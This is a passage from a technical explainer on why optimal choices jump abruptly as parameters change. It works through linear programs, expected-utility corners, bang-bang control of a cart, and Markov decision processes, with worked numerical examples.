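Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, compared all three changes in a model of a small electricity grid with solar panels, a battery and a connection to the main network. In each case, they tracked the lowest level of one decision among the optimal plans. Electricity imports jumped as their price varied. Battery capacity moved continuously as the limit on imports varied. When the efficiency of the solar panels varied, imports changed irregularly, with visible jumps.

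Changing how resources are used can even make the value jump. In another of their examples, a quantity x must lie between 0 and 5 and satisfy λx ≥ 0. If λ is negative, only x = 0 is allowed, but as soon as λ reaches zero, x can be anything from 0 to 5. As with the courier's permit, the new options appear all at once.

Whether growing ability makes the best plan jump depends on which part of the problem it changes. If a farmer can work a little longer each year, the plan shifts gradually as the available labour grows. A farmer whose vegetables get a little better each year earns a higher v, but keeps growing only wheat for years and then converts most of the farm to vegetables in one season. The courier's success rate acts like v because it changes the payoff of an option.

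Labour can enter the problem as a constraint or, if it has a price, through the objective. Suppose the farmer has no fixed supply of labour but hires it at a wage, with v still at 2. Below a wage of 0.5, the farmer hires 30 units and grows only vegetables. Between 0.5 and 1, the farmer hires 10 units and grows only wheat. A small rise in the wage past 0.5 therefore cuts employment on the farm by two thirds.

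### Why expected-utility maximisers choose all or nothing

Sharing land between crops has a counterpart in choices between actions that cannot be divided, because an agent can pick an action at random. Suppose the agent takes action i with probability pᵢ, and the action's expected utility is uᵢ. The expected utility of this lottery over actions is

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

where no probability is negative and the probabilities add up to 1. This is a linear program. With two actions the feasible set is a line segment, with three it is a triangle, and in every case its corners are the sure actions, which put probability 1 on a single option. Some sure action is therefore always best, and randomising can at most equal it. Mangasarian and Shiau's example describes exactly this choice if x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of two actions. (Decisions over many steps can also take the form of a linear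 program, with more complicated constraints.)

For the courier, taking the shortcut with probability s has the same average value as sending a share s of the parcels that way. At q = 0.92, choosing between the roads by coin toss gives an average of 6.03, less than the 6.06 from always taking the shortcut.

Expected utility is linear in probabilities even if the agent is not risk-neutral. Kelly's gambler may have a utility that curves with the size of the stake, but if the bookmaker accepts only one stake, the gambler can vary only the probability of placing that bet. This probability is just a weight in an average, so the gambler still jumps between never betting and always betting.

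The linearity comes from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If a person prefers A to B, the axiom requires them to prefer a lottery between A and a third option C to the same lottery with B in place of A. So someone indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides between them.

An expected-utility maximiser can still have a good reason to randomise if a constraint applies to averages. Suppose the courier's employer allows at most 5% of parcels to fail on average. At q = 0.92 the shortcut fails 8% of the time, so the courier can use it on at most 62.5% of trips, and using it that often is the best policy. The limit removes the old corner and creates a new one at a mixture. The best share of trips by the shortcut still jumps at q = 10/11, but only from 0 to 55%, and it then climbs gradually to 100% at q = 0.95.

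### Preferences that favour mixing

Some people may like to randomise. A parent with one concert ticket and two children might prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child, even if both would enjoy the concert equally. If the parent's utility depends only on who gets the ticket, this preference violates the independence axiom. A defender of expected utility can reply that the fair toss is part of the outcome, since a child who loses a toss feels differently from one who was passed over. With the outcomes described that way, the parent's preferences may still be linear in probabilities.

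In *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, Machina (1985) showed how random choices can come from stable preferences. *Deliberately Stochastic* explains that these preferences must be quasiconcave in probabilities, meaning that a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two. Someone with such preferences may strictly prefer a mixture of two equally good options to either one. Many models of choice under risk allow them, and *Deliberately Stochastic* cites supporting experiments from 1963 and 2000. Adeney writes in *Motivating Mixtures* that researchers have more recently asked whether people who are willing to mix in one setting are also willing to mix in others.

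Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki study agents who choose probabilities to maximise expected utility minus the sum of a convex function c of each probability, which can reward the agent for randomising. If the courier has such preferences, with c(p) = p²/4, the payoff is strictly concave in s, and the best probability of taking the shortcut is one half plus the payoff gap, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. This probability rises from zero at q of about 0.82 to 100% at q = 1. It is 45% at q = 0.90 and 56% at q = 0.92, while the ordinary courier goes from 0 to 100% between those two values.

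Choices can still jump without linearity. A person who dislikes mixing will always choose a sure action, and will switch between sure actions just as abruptly as an expected-utility maximiser.

Someone who varies their choices may like to mix, but they may also be indifferent or make mistakes. A better test is to offer to sell them a coin toss that decides for them. An expected-utility maximiser would pay nothing for it. At q = 10/11, the courier with c(p) = p²/4 would give up as much as 0.125 in utility for it, a quarter of the most the shortcut can gain over the safe road.

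## Why does an optimal controller switch between extremes?

The farmer chose one plan for the whole season, but in optimal control the decision-maker chooses again at every moment, such as how hard to accelerate throughout a journey. If the control has fixed limits and enters the problem linearly, the best control usually stays at one limit and then jumps to the other.

Engineers call switching between extremes bang-bang control, after the bangs a relay makes as it switches on and off. In *On the “bang-bang” control problem*, Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1956) studied how to bring systems that obey linear equations to zero in the least time. They defined a control as bang-bang if each of its components takes only two values, b and −b. They cite a 1952 thesis by Bushaw and a 1954 abstract by LaSalle, whose paper *The ‘bang-bang’ principle* followed in 1960. For linear systems, the principle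 is that a bang-bang control can reach any state that some other permitted control can reach, and in the same time, so using only the extremes never makes a controller slower.

### The maximum principle

The general tool is the maximum principle, which the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s. Suppose the state x of a system changes at the rate f(x, u), where u is the control, and the controller pays a running cost L(x, u). The Hamiltonian is

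H = p · f(x, u) − L(x, u).

Each component of p is roughly how much a small increase in the matching component of the state would reduce later costs. The vector p changes over time at the rate −∂H/∂x. As Liberzon (2011) explains in a textbook on optimal control, the best control must maximise H at every instant, given the state and p at that instant.

If u enters both f and L linearly, the Hamiltonian has the form

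H = (terms without u) + φ(t)u,

and φ is known as the switching function. When u must lie between −1 and 1, the controller faces the payoff ta from earlier afresh at each instant, with φ in place of t. The best control is therefore 1 if φ is positive and −1 if φ is negative, with a tie at zero.

### A cart that must stop at a target

Suppose a driver wants to stop a cart at a target as quickly as possible. The cart has position x and velocity v, and the target is at x = 0. The driver sets the acceleration u, which must lie between −1 and 1 metres per second squared. A negative u brakes a cart that is moving forward and then drives it backwards.

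The position changes at the rate v and the velocity at the rate u, and each second costs 1, so

H = p₁v + p₂u − 1.

The switching function is p₂. Since x does not appear in H, p₁ is constant. This means p₂ changes at the constant rate −p₁, so its graph is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. (It cannot be zero throughout, because p₁ would then be zero too and H would equal −1, whereas H must equal zero along a quickest trip.) The driver therefore always uses full power in one direction or the other, and switches at most once.

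To find where the switch comes, work back from the target. A cart moving forward at speed v needs v seconds of full braking to stop, and covers v²/2 metres in that time. The driver must start braking at x = −v²/2. For a cart coming from the other side, the point is x = v²/2. Together these give the switching curve

x = −v|v|/2.

The best policy is u = 1 when x is less than −v|v|/2 and u = −1 when x is greater. When x equals −v|v|/2, the driver brakes all the way to the target.

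If the cart starts at rest d metres from its destination, it reaches a speed of τ metres per second after accelerating for τ seconds and has covered τ²/2 metres. Braking covers another τ²/2 metres, so the driver must switch when τ² = d. The driver therefore accelerates for √d seconds and brakes for √d seconds, or 10 seconds each for a 100-metre trip.

The maximum principle gives only a necessary condition, but a short argument confirms the answer for this trip. If the cart starts and ends at rest and the trip takes T seconds, its speed after t seconds is at most the smaller of t and T − t. The cart can therefore cover at most T²/4 metres, so travelling d metres takes at least 2√d seconds. Only full acceleration followed by full braking achieves this minimum time.

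The cart can change direction without the control switching. If the cart is passing the target at 1 metre per second, the driver sets u = −1 for about 1.71 seconds. The cart stops after the first second, half a metre past the target, and starts back with u still at −1. The driver then sets u = 1 for the last 0.71 seconds.

### Two kinds of jump

The control jumps during a single trip, when the state crosses the switching curve. The least time to the target is continuous there, though it can change steeply. A cart that is ε metres past the curve overshoots the target by ε metres even under full braking, and needs another 2√ε seconds to come back. An overshoot of one centimetre therefore adds a fifth of a second.

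The control at a fixed instant can also jump when some parameter of the problem changes. Let the maximum acceleration be a, which is the cart's ability in this example. The switching time is then √(d/a), and the whole trip takes twice as long. For a trip of 100 metres:

| Maximum acceleration a | Switching time | Trip time | Control at 9.5 s | Distance covered by 9.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.00 s | 20.00 s | +1.00 | 45.1 m |
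| 1.10 | 9.53 s | 19.07 s | +1.10 | 49.6 m |
| 1.12 | 9.45 s | 18.90 s | −1.12 | 50.5 m |
| 1.21 | 9.09 s | 18.18 s | −1.21 | 54.4 m |

Raising a from 1.10 to 1.12 moves the switching time by less than a tenth of a second and hardly changes the cart's path, but it flips the control 9.5 seconds into the trip from full acceleration to full braking.

The courier's behaviour changed much more because the same payoff gap, 5.5q − 5, applied to every trip, so all the trips switched roads together. The cart's switching function varies over time, so a small change in *a* reverses the control only at instants when the function is close to zero. If the function crosses zero with a nonzero slope, the crossing point moves smoothly as *a* changes.

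A driver with a choice of destinations can still behave like the courier. Suppose one station is 81 metres to the left and another is 100 metres to the right, and unloading takes 2 seconds longer on the left. Going left takes 18/√a + 2 seconds in total, and going right takes 20/√a. These times are equal at a = 1. A slightly weaker cart should go left and a slightly stronger one should go right, so a small change in strength can reverse the control from the first instant and move the stopping point by 181 metres. Increasing the cart's strength changes the switching time smoothly as long as the destination stays the same, but it can also change which destination is best.

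### What effort costs

So far, the driver's effort has carried no penalty. If it carries a penalty c(u), the driver maximises φu − c(u) at each instant. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021), which found that trained agents often use extreme actions, compares three penalties. With no penalty, the control is full on or full reverse. With a penalty of |u|, it is full on when φ is above 1, off when φ is between −1 and 1, and full reverse when φ is below −1. With a penalty of u², the best control is φ/2, or the nearest limit if φ/2 is outside the permitted range, so it is generally not bang-bang.

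Three 100-metre trips show the difference. "Fuel" is |u| added up over the trip, and "squared effort" is u² added up the same way.

| What the driver minimises | Acceleration | Trip time | Fuel | Squared effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 1 for 10 s, then −1 for 10 s | 20 s | 20 | 20 |
| time plus 1.5 times fuel | 1 for 5 s, 0 for 15 s, −1 for 5 s | 25 s | 10 | 10 |
| squared effort, with 25 s allowed | falls steadily from 0.96 to −0.96 | 25 s | 12 | 7.68 |

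A penalty on fuel use lets the cart coast, but the control still jumps, now in two steps, because |u| consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. This shape adds zero to the likely optimal values without making the payoff strictly concave. If using a unit of fuel is penalized as much as taking λ extra seconds, the driver accelerates for √(d/(1 + 2λ)) seconds, so the coasting period grows gradually from nothing as λ rises from zero.

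The same structure can arise in planning drug doses. A dose cannot be negative, so a penalty proportional to its size is linear over the whole permitted range. *Implementation and acceleration of optimal control for systems biology* presents a model of leukaemia treatment whose penalty is linear in the dose and in the amount of leukaemia. The best dose is always either zero or the maximum, 0.3. The model counts no harm after the planning period, so the future harm from leukaemia falls to zero as the end approaches, and the best plan always stops the drug shortly before then. This early stop is not medical advice, because it results from the modeller's choice of when to stop counting harm.

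A quadratic price removes the jump altogether if the limits never bind. Suppose the driver wants to minimise x² + ru² added up over an unlimited time, and can use any acceleration. The best policy is

u = −x/√r − √2 v/r^¼,

which is linear in position and velocity. Its coefficients vary smoothly with the price r. Engineers call such a policy a linear quadratic regulator. Other strictly convex prices can have the same effect. For a system whose velocity the controller sets directly, Liberzon derives the policy u = −0.76x when the cost is x⁴ + u⁴.

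### Shrinking the price of effort

When the control is limited, a small quadratic penalty on effort turns the jump into a steep ramp. Suppose the driver minimises the trip time plus α/2 times the squared effort. The best control is then p₂/α, cut off at 1 and −1. Since p₂ changes linearly with time, the driver accelerates fully, moves the control steadily from 1 to −1, and then brakes fully.

For the 100-metre trip, the ramp lasts about 14.4 seconds when α is 1, 1.9 seconds when α is 0.1 and 0.2 seconds when α is 0.01. The corresponding trip times are 21.7, 20.03 and 20.0003 seconds. If α is 2 or more, the ramp takes up the whole trip. As α shrinks to zero, so does the ramp, and the driver's behaviour approaches the abrupt solution.

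*Adaptive regularization and discretization of bang-bang optimal control problems* (Wachsmuth, 2013) gives rates for this convergence when the controller tries to bring a linear system close to a desired state. If the time that the switching function spends within ε of zero is at most proportional to ε, the average gap between the smooth and the abrupt control is at most proportional to α. The largest gap does not shrink, because a smooth control can match at most one side of the abrupt control's jump from 1 to −1.

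Engineers use such prices to smooth the control because abrupt controls are hard to compute. In a shooting method, a computer guesses the initial prices p, simulates the trip and corrects the guess by how far the cart misses the target. Each correction relies on the slope of the miss with respect to the guess, which may not exist where the control jumps. *New smoothing techniques for solving bang-bang optimal control problems* (Bertrand and Epenoy, 2002) therefore adds a cost term with a small parameter and changes the parameter step by step, using each solution to help find the next.

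*Smooth regularization of bang-bang optimal control problems* achieves a similar result without penalizing effort. It adds weak extra controls and requires the squares of all the controls to add up to at most 1. This replaces the interval from −1 to 1 with a disc or a ball, so the optimal point can move continuously along the boundary. Under suitable assumptions, the solution converges to the original problem's solution as the extra controls become weaker.

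### When the switching function stays at zero

The sign of φ does not determine the control while φ stays at zero. Control theorists call such a stretch of the path a singular arc. Liberzon gives an example that one can picture as a boat on a river whose current is fastest in midstream. The boat's remaining distance falls at the rate 1 − y², where y is its distance from midstream, and the pilot can change y at any rate u between −1 and 1. If the boat starts in midstream and must also finish there, any steering would take it into slower water, so the only optimal control is u = 0, midway between its limits.

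The maximum principle still applies, but less directly. The costate of y is zero for the whole trip, so H is the same for every u, and maximizing it doesn't determine the control. The pilot instead finds the control from the requirement that the costate stay at zero. The costate changes at the rate −2p₁y, so y must also stay at zero, which means the pilot doesn't steer.

If the boat starts half a unit from midstream and has far to go, the pilot steers at the full rate until it reaches midstream and then stops steering. Starting slightly further out makes the pilot stop steering later by the same small amount. *Structural stability for bang–singular–bang extremals in the minimum time problem* (2013) proves a similar general result for quickest trips that begin and end with the control at its limits and have a singular arc in between. Under its assumptions, a small change in a parameter preserves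 this pattern and moves the start of the singular arc only slightly.

Singular arcs are more fragile if the payoff from the control can vary over time. Suppose someone pays the pilot a tiny amount for steering left during one millisecond, right during the next, and so on. Each swing barely moves the boat from midstream, so the pilot does best to keep the steering at one limit or the other for the whole trip, switching every millisecond. However small the payment, it has this effect if it alternates fast enough.

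In *Stability and genericity of bang-bang controls in affine problems*, Domínguez Corella and Wachsmuth (2023) study a broad class of problems in which the control enters linearly. They prove that a uniquely best control changes little on average under every sufficiently small change in the price of the control if and only if it is bang-bang, meaning that it takes only extreme values and can jump between them over time. Rapid swings around an intermediate value can imitate it, but an extreme value can't be imitated this way because it is a corner of the permitted range. They also prove that almost every small change of this kind, in a precise topological sense, produces a problem with a single best control, which is bang-bang.

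### Infinitely many switches

A bang-bang control can switch more than once or twice. Fuller's problem keeps the cart and its limits but adds up x² over time instead of counting seconds. As Liberzon reports, the best control then switches infinitely many times before the cart stops at the target, all within a finite time. The switching curve is

x = −0.445v|v|,

with 0.445 where the quickest trip has 0.5.

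This small difference means that the driver always brakes too late to stop at the target. A cart that starts braking at speed v comes to rest 0.055v² beyond it. The cart then heads back, meets the switching curve on the other side at a speed of about 0.24v, and overshoots again by a smaller distance. Each leg takes about 24% as long as the one before, so the total time is finite. Overshooting is worthwhile because the quantity being minimized depends on how far the cart is from the target, not on when it finally stops. By arriving fast, the driver spends less time far from the target but some extra time very close to it.

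The number of switches can also jump. If the cost is |x| raised to a power ν, the best control switches at most once when ν is below about 0.35 and infinitely many times when ν is above that.

Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls*, point out that such chattering is common. For an important class of problems with one control, it survives any sufficiently small change. It also occurs in quickest trips when the state has three or more components. Boarotto and Sigalotti (2017), in *Time-Optimal Trajectories of Generic Control-Affine Systems Have at Worst Iterated Fuller Singularities*, show that for typical systems with one control, the quickest control is smooth except at a countable set of times, meaning times that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

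To prevent chattering, Caponigro and colleagues penalize the total amount by which the control moves up and down. Infinitely many switches between 1 and −1 would incur an infinite penalty, so the optimal control no longer chatters. A quadratic penalty on effort would not discourage these switches, because u² is the same at both extremes. As the weight on the movement penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal value of the objective converges to that of the original problem, and the path converges to an optimal one. In Fuller's problem, a driver who skips the later switches does only slightly worse, since each leg adds only about 1/1200 as much to the objective as the leg before.

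## How can a gradual gain in ability flip the best policy over many steps?

The cart driver knew exactly what each push would do. When the effects of actions are uncertain, the standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

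The agent maximises its expected total reward, but a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The number γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

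Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The best policy takes an action with the highest Q in every state. In any one state the agent therefore compares a few numbers, as the courier did, but each number already includes the results of all later choices.

### A linear program over visits

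The payoff over many steps is not linear in the probabilities that a policy gives to actions. If an agent randomises at two forks in a row, the chance of taking a particular route is a product of two probabilities. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, use a standard change of variables that makes it linear. Let m(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit t steps from now counting γᵗ. The expected total reward is then

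Σ R(s, a) m(s, a),

and the constraints are that no m is negative and that, for every state s,

Σ m(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) m(s′, a′).

The left side adds up the visits to s over all actions. The right side is the probability ρ(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this linear program to Manne (1960) and d'Epenoux (1963).

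For example, suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, which ends the task, or start a 20-step plan. Each step succeeds with probability q. Any failure ends the task with no reward, and finishing the plan gives a reward of 10. Rewards are not discounted. If the agent takes the sure reward with probability y and starts the plan with probability x, then x + y = 1, and the expected visits are qx to the second step, q²x to the third, and q²⁰x to the finish. The agent maximises y + 10q²⁰x. The feasible set is a line segment whose endpoints are always taking the sure reward and always starting the plan.

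Both ends are deterministic policies, which give a single action in each state. Wu and colleagues prove that the corners of the feasible set are always exactly the visit counts of deterministic policies. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) gives a short counting argument for one direction. The program has one equation per state, and a corner has no more nonzero quantities than equations. If the agent might start in any state, every state gets visits and needs at least one nonzero quantity, so none is left over for a second action. (A limit on average costs adds another constraint and can make randomising optimal, as the employer's limit on failed parcels did.)

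Rewards appear only in the objective. Changing the rewards tilts the objective and can make the best policy jump from one corner to another, as the farmer's plan did when the price of vegetables rose. The transition probabilities and the discount factor appear only in the constraints, so changing them can move the corners. As q rises, the corner where the agent starts the plan slides towards more visits to the finish, while the corner where it takes the sure reward stays still. The best policy switches when the sliding corner's payoff overtakes the other's.

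Whether an ability appears in the objective or the constraints depends partly on how we set up the problem. We included the courier's success rate in the shortcut's expected payoff, but we could instead have treated "delivered" and "stuck" as separate states and put the success rate in the transition probabilities.

### What a small change in reward can do

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu varies only the reward. If the largest change in any reward is r, no action value can change by more than r/(1 − γ). To see why, let D be the largest change in any action value. By the Bellman equation, an action value changes by at most r from its own reward and by at most γD from what comes later. So D is at most r + γD, and therefore at most r/(1 − γ). Adding r to every reward reaches this limit exactly but leaves the best policy unchanged, because every option gains the same amount.

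Xu proves that the best policy varies continuously with the reward if each state has exactly one best action, both for the given rewards and for all sufficiently similar ones. With finitely many actions, this means that small enough changes in reward leave the best policy unchanged. For example, if the best action's value is at least 1 higher than the next best action's in every state and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the best policy stays the same as long as each reward changes by less than 0.005.

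At a tie, continuity fails. Suppose two actions, a₁ and a₂, are equally good in some state and the policy picks a₁. Xu shows that an arbitrarily small change in reward can make a₂ the only best action. It would be awkward to prove this by changing a reward and following the effects, because they can spread through many states. Xu works backwards instead. The proof raises the action value of a₂ by ε, leaves its tied rivals alone, and then rearranges the Bellman equation to find the reward that produces these action values:

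R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

No reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)ε. Suppose the courier is indifferent between the two roads, γ is 0.9, and the courier drives to the depot just before choosing. To raise only the shortcut's action value by 0.01, we can add 0.01 to the reward for taking it. But this makes being at the depot worth 0.01 more, so we must also cut the reward for driving there by 0.009. As ε shrinks to zero, the rewards return to their original values, yet a₂ remains the only best action for every positive ε, so a policy that picks a₁ at the tie must jump.

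The proof shows that some small changes, but not necessarily all, cause a jump at a tie. Xu also proves that a bonus for randomness removes the discontinuity.

Predicting an agent's behaviour is risky when its best options are nearly tied. Wu and colleagues study a defender who places decoys in a computer network to lure an attacker. If the defender is slightly wrong about the attacker's rewards, the result can be much worse for the defender, because the attacker's best response can jump. They propose placing decoys so that the attacker prefers the behaviour the defender wants by some margin. This is possible whenever the defender could get the best possible result, assuming ties break in the defender's favour, without spending the whole budget.

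### From reward to ability

Xu's theorems don't cover changes in what actions achieve. In Xu's application to language models, the state is the text so far and an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). Greater skill can't change what adding a token does to the text. But an agent that drives, climbs or runs experiments improves largely by making its actions more likely to work.

Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two decision processes with similar rewards and similar transition probabilities have similar action values. In their bound, a change in the probability of reaching a state matters more when that state is more valuable. The effect can be large over long tasks. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so its value is 100. If each step now has a 0.1% chance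 of ending the task, the value drops to about 91.

Action values change continuously with ability, so the best policy can switch only at an ability level where two actions tie for best, as in a single choice. For the switch to last, the difference between their payoffs must also change sign as ability grows.

This result depends on discounting. If an agent instead maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, even the value can jump. Suppose a state gives no reward, and the agent's only action there leads with probability θ to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The long-run average is 0 if θ is zero and 1 if θ is positive, however small. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives another average-reward example, in which an arbitrarily small change makes some optimal actions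 suboptimal. After the change, the agent must give up some reward to revisit a state that it could previously revisit without loss. If the change is tiny, a learner in the original process cannot confidently rule out the changed one, so it may never know whether those actions are exactly optimal or only nearly so.

### When a long plan becomes worth starting

In the 20-step plan, ability is the probability q that a single step succeeds. The plan is worth 10q²⁰, which equals the sure reward of 1 when q is about 0.891.

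| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing | Worth of the plan | Best choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 0.39 | sure reward | 1 |
| 0.88 | 7.8% | 0.78 | sure reward | 1 |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 1.22 | plan | 1.22 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 3.58 | plan | 3.58 |

Raising the reliability of each step from 0.88 to 0.90 increases the chance of finishing by more than half, because the improvement compounds over 20 steps. The plan's value is therefore a steep but continuous function of q. The agent's choice, however, jumps from collecting 1 every time to following a plan that leaves it with nothing about seven times in eight.

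The failure rate is so high because the prize is ten times the sure reward, which makes the plan worth starting once the chance of finishing exceeds one in ten, however many steps it has. To reach that chance, each step's reliability must be 0.63 in a 5-step plan, 0.891 in a 20-step plan and 0.977 in a 100-step plan. If an agent has many such plans, steady gains in reliability make longer and longer ones worth starting.

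Now suppose the agent can abandon the plan before any step and take the sure reward. With one step left, continuing is best if q is above 0.1. With ten steps left, q must be above 0.79, and with all twenty left, above 0.891. As q rises, the best action therefore flips at the last step first, then at the one before it, and so on back to the start.

An observer wouldn't see the first nineteen flips, because the agent never begins the plan. At q = 0.88, an agent placed two steps into the plan would continue, since the rest is worth slightly more than 1, but it would refuse to start from the beginning. When the twentieth flip comes, at the start, the agent begins the plan and all the earlier flips affect its behavior at once. Putting the agent partway through the plan and checking whether it continues could give advance warning.

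### Why an early flip matters more

A flip in one state can change which states the agent visits for the rest of the task. In the linear program for an endless task, the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A flip in the first state can redirect 99 of them, while one in a state the agent reaches only after 200 steps can redirect at most about 13.

This makes the possible harm to outsiders larger than in a single choice. Suppose each attempted step of the 20-step plan causes a neighbour a loss of 0.5. The agent attempts no steps just below the switching point and about 8.3 on average just above it, so the neighbour's expected loss jumps from 0 to about 4.1.

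An early flip has a much smaller effect if the two paths soon rejoin. Taking a different door out of a building may change only the first minute of a journey. Similarly, reversing the cart's control 9.5 seconds into its trip hardly changed its path.

### A runner and a treadmill

An agent's best policy can also flip as the agent gets faster. In the treadmill example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, the agent can collect a reward of 1 in a nearby room, or 10 beyond the treadmill if it is fast enough to cross it.

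The example leaves out how long crossing takes, so the value jumps from 1 to 10 when the agent's speed passes the treadmill's. As with the courier's permit, the policy switches because a new outcome becomes reachable, not because two options are tied.

Discounting for the time spent crossing makes the value continuous again. Suppose the belt is 10 metres long and moves at 2 metres per second, the nearby reward is immediate, and every second of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. An agent with speed v needs 10/(v − 2) seconds to cross. At 2.2 metres per second, crossing takes 50 seconds and the far reward is worth 0.77. At 2.25, crossing takes 40 seconds and the reward is worth 1.29. The best choice switches at about 2.22 metres per second, where both rewards are worth 1. An agent whose speed is between 2 and 2.22 could cross but does better by taking the nearby reward. With weaker discounting,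 the switching speed moves closer to 2 and the value rises more steeply beyond it.

The paper describes the best policy as generally changing continuously with the task, except at sparse discontinuities. It notes that one could contrive exceptions to this pattern, but reports none encountered in practice.

### Looking further ahead

An agent's ability may also mean how far ahead it plans, which the discount factor γ can represent, although in many models γ describes what the agent wants, not what it can do. Suppose the agent can have 1 now or 3 after ten steps. The later reward is worth 3γ¹⁰ now, which is 0.94 at γ = 0.89 and 1.05 at γ = 0.90. Waiting becomes the best choice once γ passes about 0.896.

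Reliability has the same effect as the discount factor here. If each of the ten steps succeeds with probability q and a failure forfeits the reward, waiting is worth 3(qγ)¹⁰. At γ = 0.95, the agent should wait only if q is above about 0.943. An agent can therefore switch to the later reward because it has become more reliable, without becoming more patient.

If the agent instead counts rewards in full up to a fixed number of steps and ignores everything beyond, its planning horizon grows only in whole steps. With a horizon of nine steps, it values waiting at 1 less than taking the reward now. With ten, it values waiting at 2 more, so its choice switches without the two options ever being tied.

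### How often can the best policy change?

In the waiting example, the best choice switches once as γ rises from 0 to 1. In general it can switch several times, but only finitely many if the numbers of states and actions are finite. This follows from an argument for a theorem that Blackwell proved in 1962. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the argument. For any fixed policy, the Bellman equation without the maximum is a set of linear equations, whose solution gives the policy's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, one can overtake another at only finitely many points.

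Blackwell proved that a single policy is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Pitera and Stettner (2026) note in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that the same reasoning divides the range of discount factors into finitely many segments, each with one policy that is optimal throughout. They also show that the reasoning fails for an agent that is sensitive to risk in a certain way, because its best rule may change from one step to the next, so there are infinitely many policies to compare.

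A policy can stop being best and later become best again. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and an option that pays 6 after one step and −8 after two. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ².

| Discount factor | Worth of 1 now | Worth of 6, then −8 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 now |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 6, then −8 |
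| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 now |

The agent switches at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. A very short-sighted agent gives the 6 too little weight to choose it, a moderately short-sighted one chooses it, and a far-sighted one avoids it because a loss follows. Someone who saw only the first and last agents might conclude that foresight made no difference. A third option is worth 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9, which equals 1 at γ = 3/4 and is less than 1 at every other γ. The payoff gap reaches zero there without changing sign, so the agent has a tie but no reason to switch on either side.

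Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that such reversals can happen any even number of times, at any chosen discount factors. For example, they construct a process with six states and two policies in which the best policy switches at discount factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This could not happen in the farmer's case, where each plan was best over a single range of prices. Unlike a changing price, a changing discount factor reshapes the feasible set, so a corner that has stopped being optimal can become optimal again.

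The number of states limits how often the better of two policies can change as the discount rate γ rises. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis, proves that the values of two policies from a given state can tie at most 2n − 1 times as γ rises from 0 to 1, where n is the number of states, unless they tie for every γ. This slightly improves Lippman's bound of 2n + 1. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses Lippman's work to limit how many different sets of optimal policies a single reward function can have.

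If nothing is random and only one state gives a reward, the thesis shows that the agent should take the shortest route there whatever its discount factor γ, so the best policy never switches. Without randomness, a switch requires a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Chance can create a switch even with a single goal. Suppose the agent can reach the goal either by a gamble that takes one step and works half the time, or by a sure route that takes two steps. If failing the gamble ends the task, the gamble is best when γ is below 1/2 and the sure route is best when γ is above 1/2.

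It is hard to know when the last switch has passed. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a discount factor γ beyond which no more switches can occur, but their bound is extremely conservative. For a two-state process whose probabilities and rewards are all multiples of 0.1, with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is within about 4 × 10⁻²³ of 1. Actual switches usually occur at much lower values of γ, but they can still occur close to 1. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 1.01 after a thousand steps should wait only if γ is above about 0.99999.

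The argument about polynomials also applies to reliability, q. If γ is fixed below 1 and the transition probabilities are polynomials in q, the value of each policy is a ratio of polynomials in q, so the best policy again switches only finitely often as q rises, though it can switch back. Suppose an agent earns 6 if its first step succeeds, but must then attempt a second step that loses it 8 if it succeeds. Without discounting, trying the first step is worth 6q − 8q². If the agent could instead take a sure payoff of 1, it should try the first step only when q is between 1/4 and 1/2.

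## What turns the jump into a slope?

An agent that maximises expected reward switches completely from one option to another, because mixing the two would lower its expected reward unless they tie. Its behaviour can change gradually if its designers also reward it for acting unpredictably, or penalise it for departing from the policy it started with. Behaviour across many decisions can also change gradually if each decision flips at a different level of ability.

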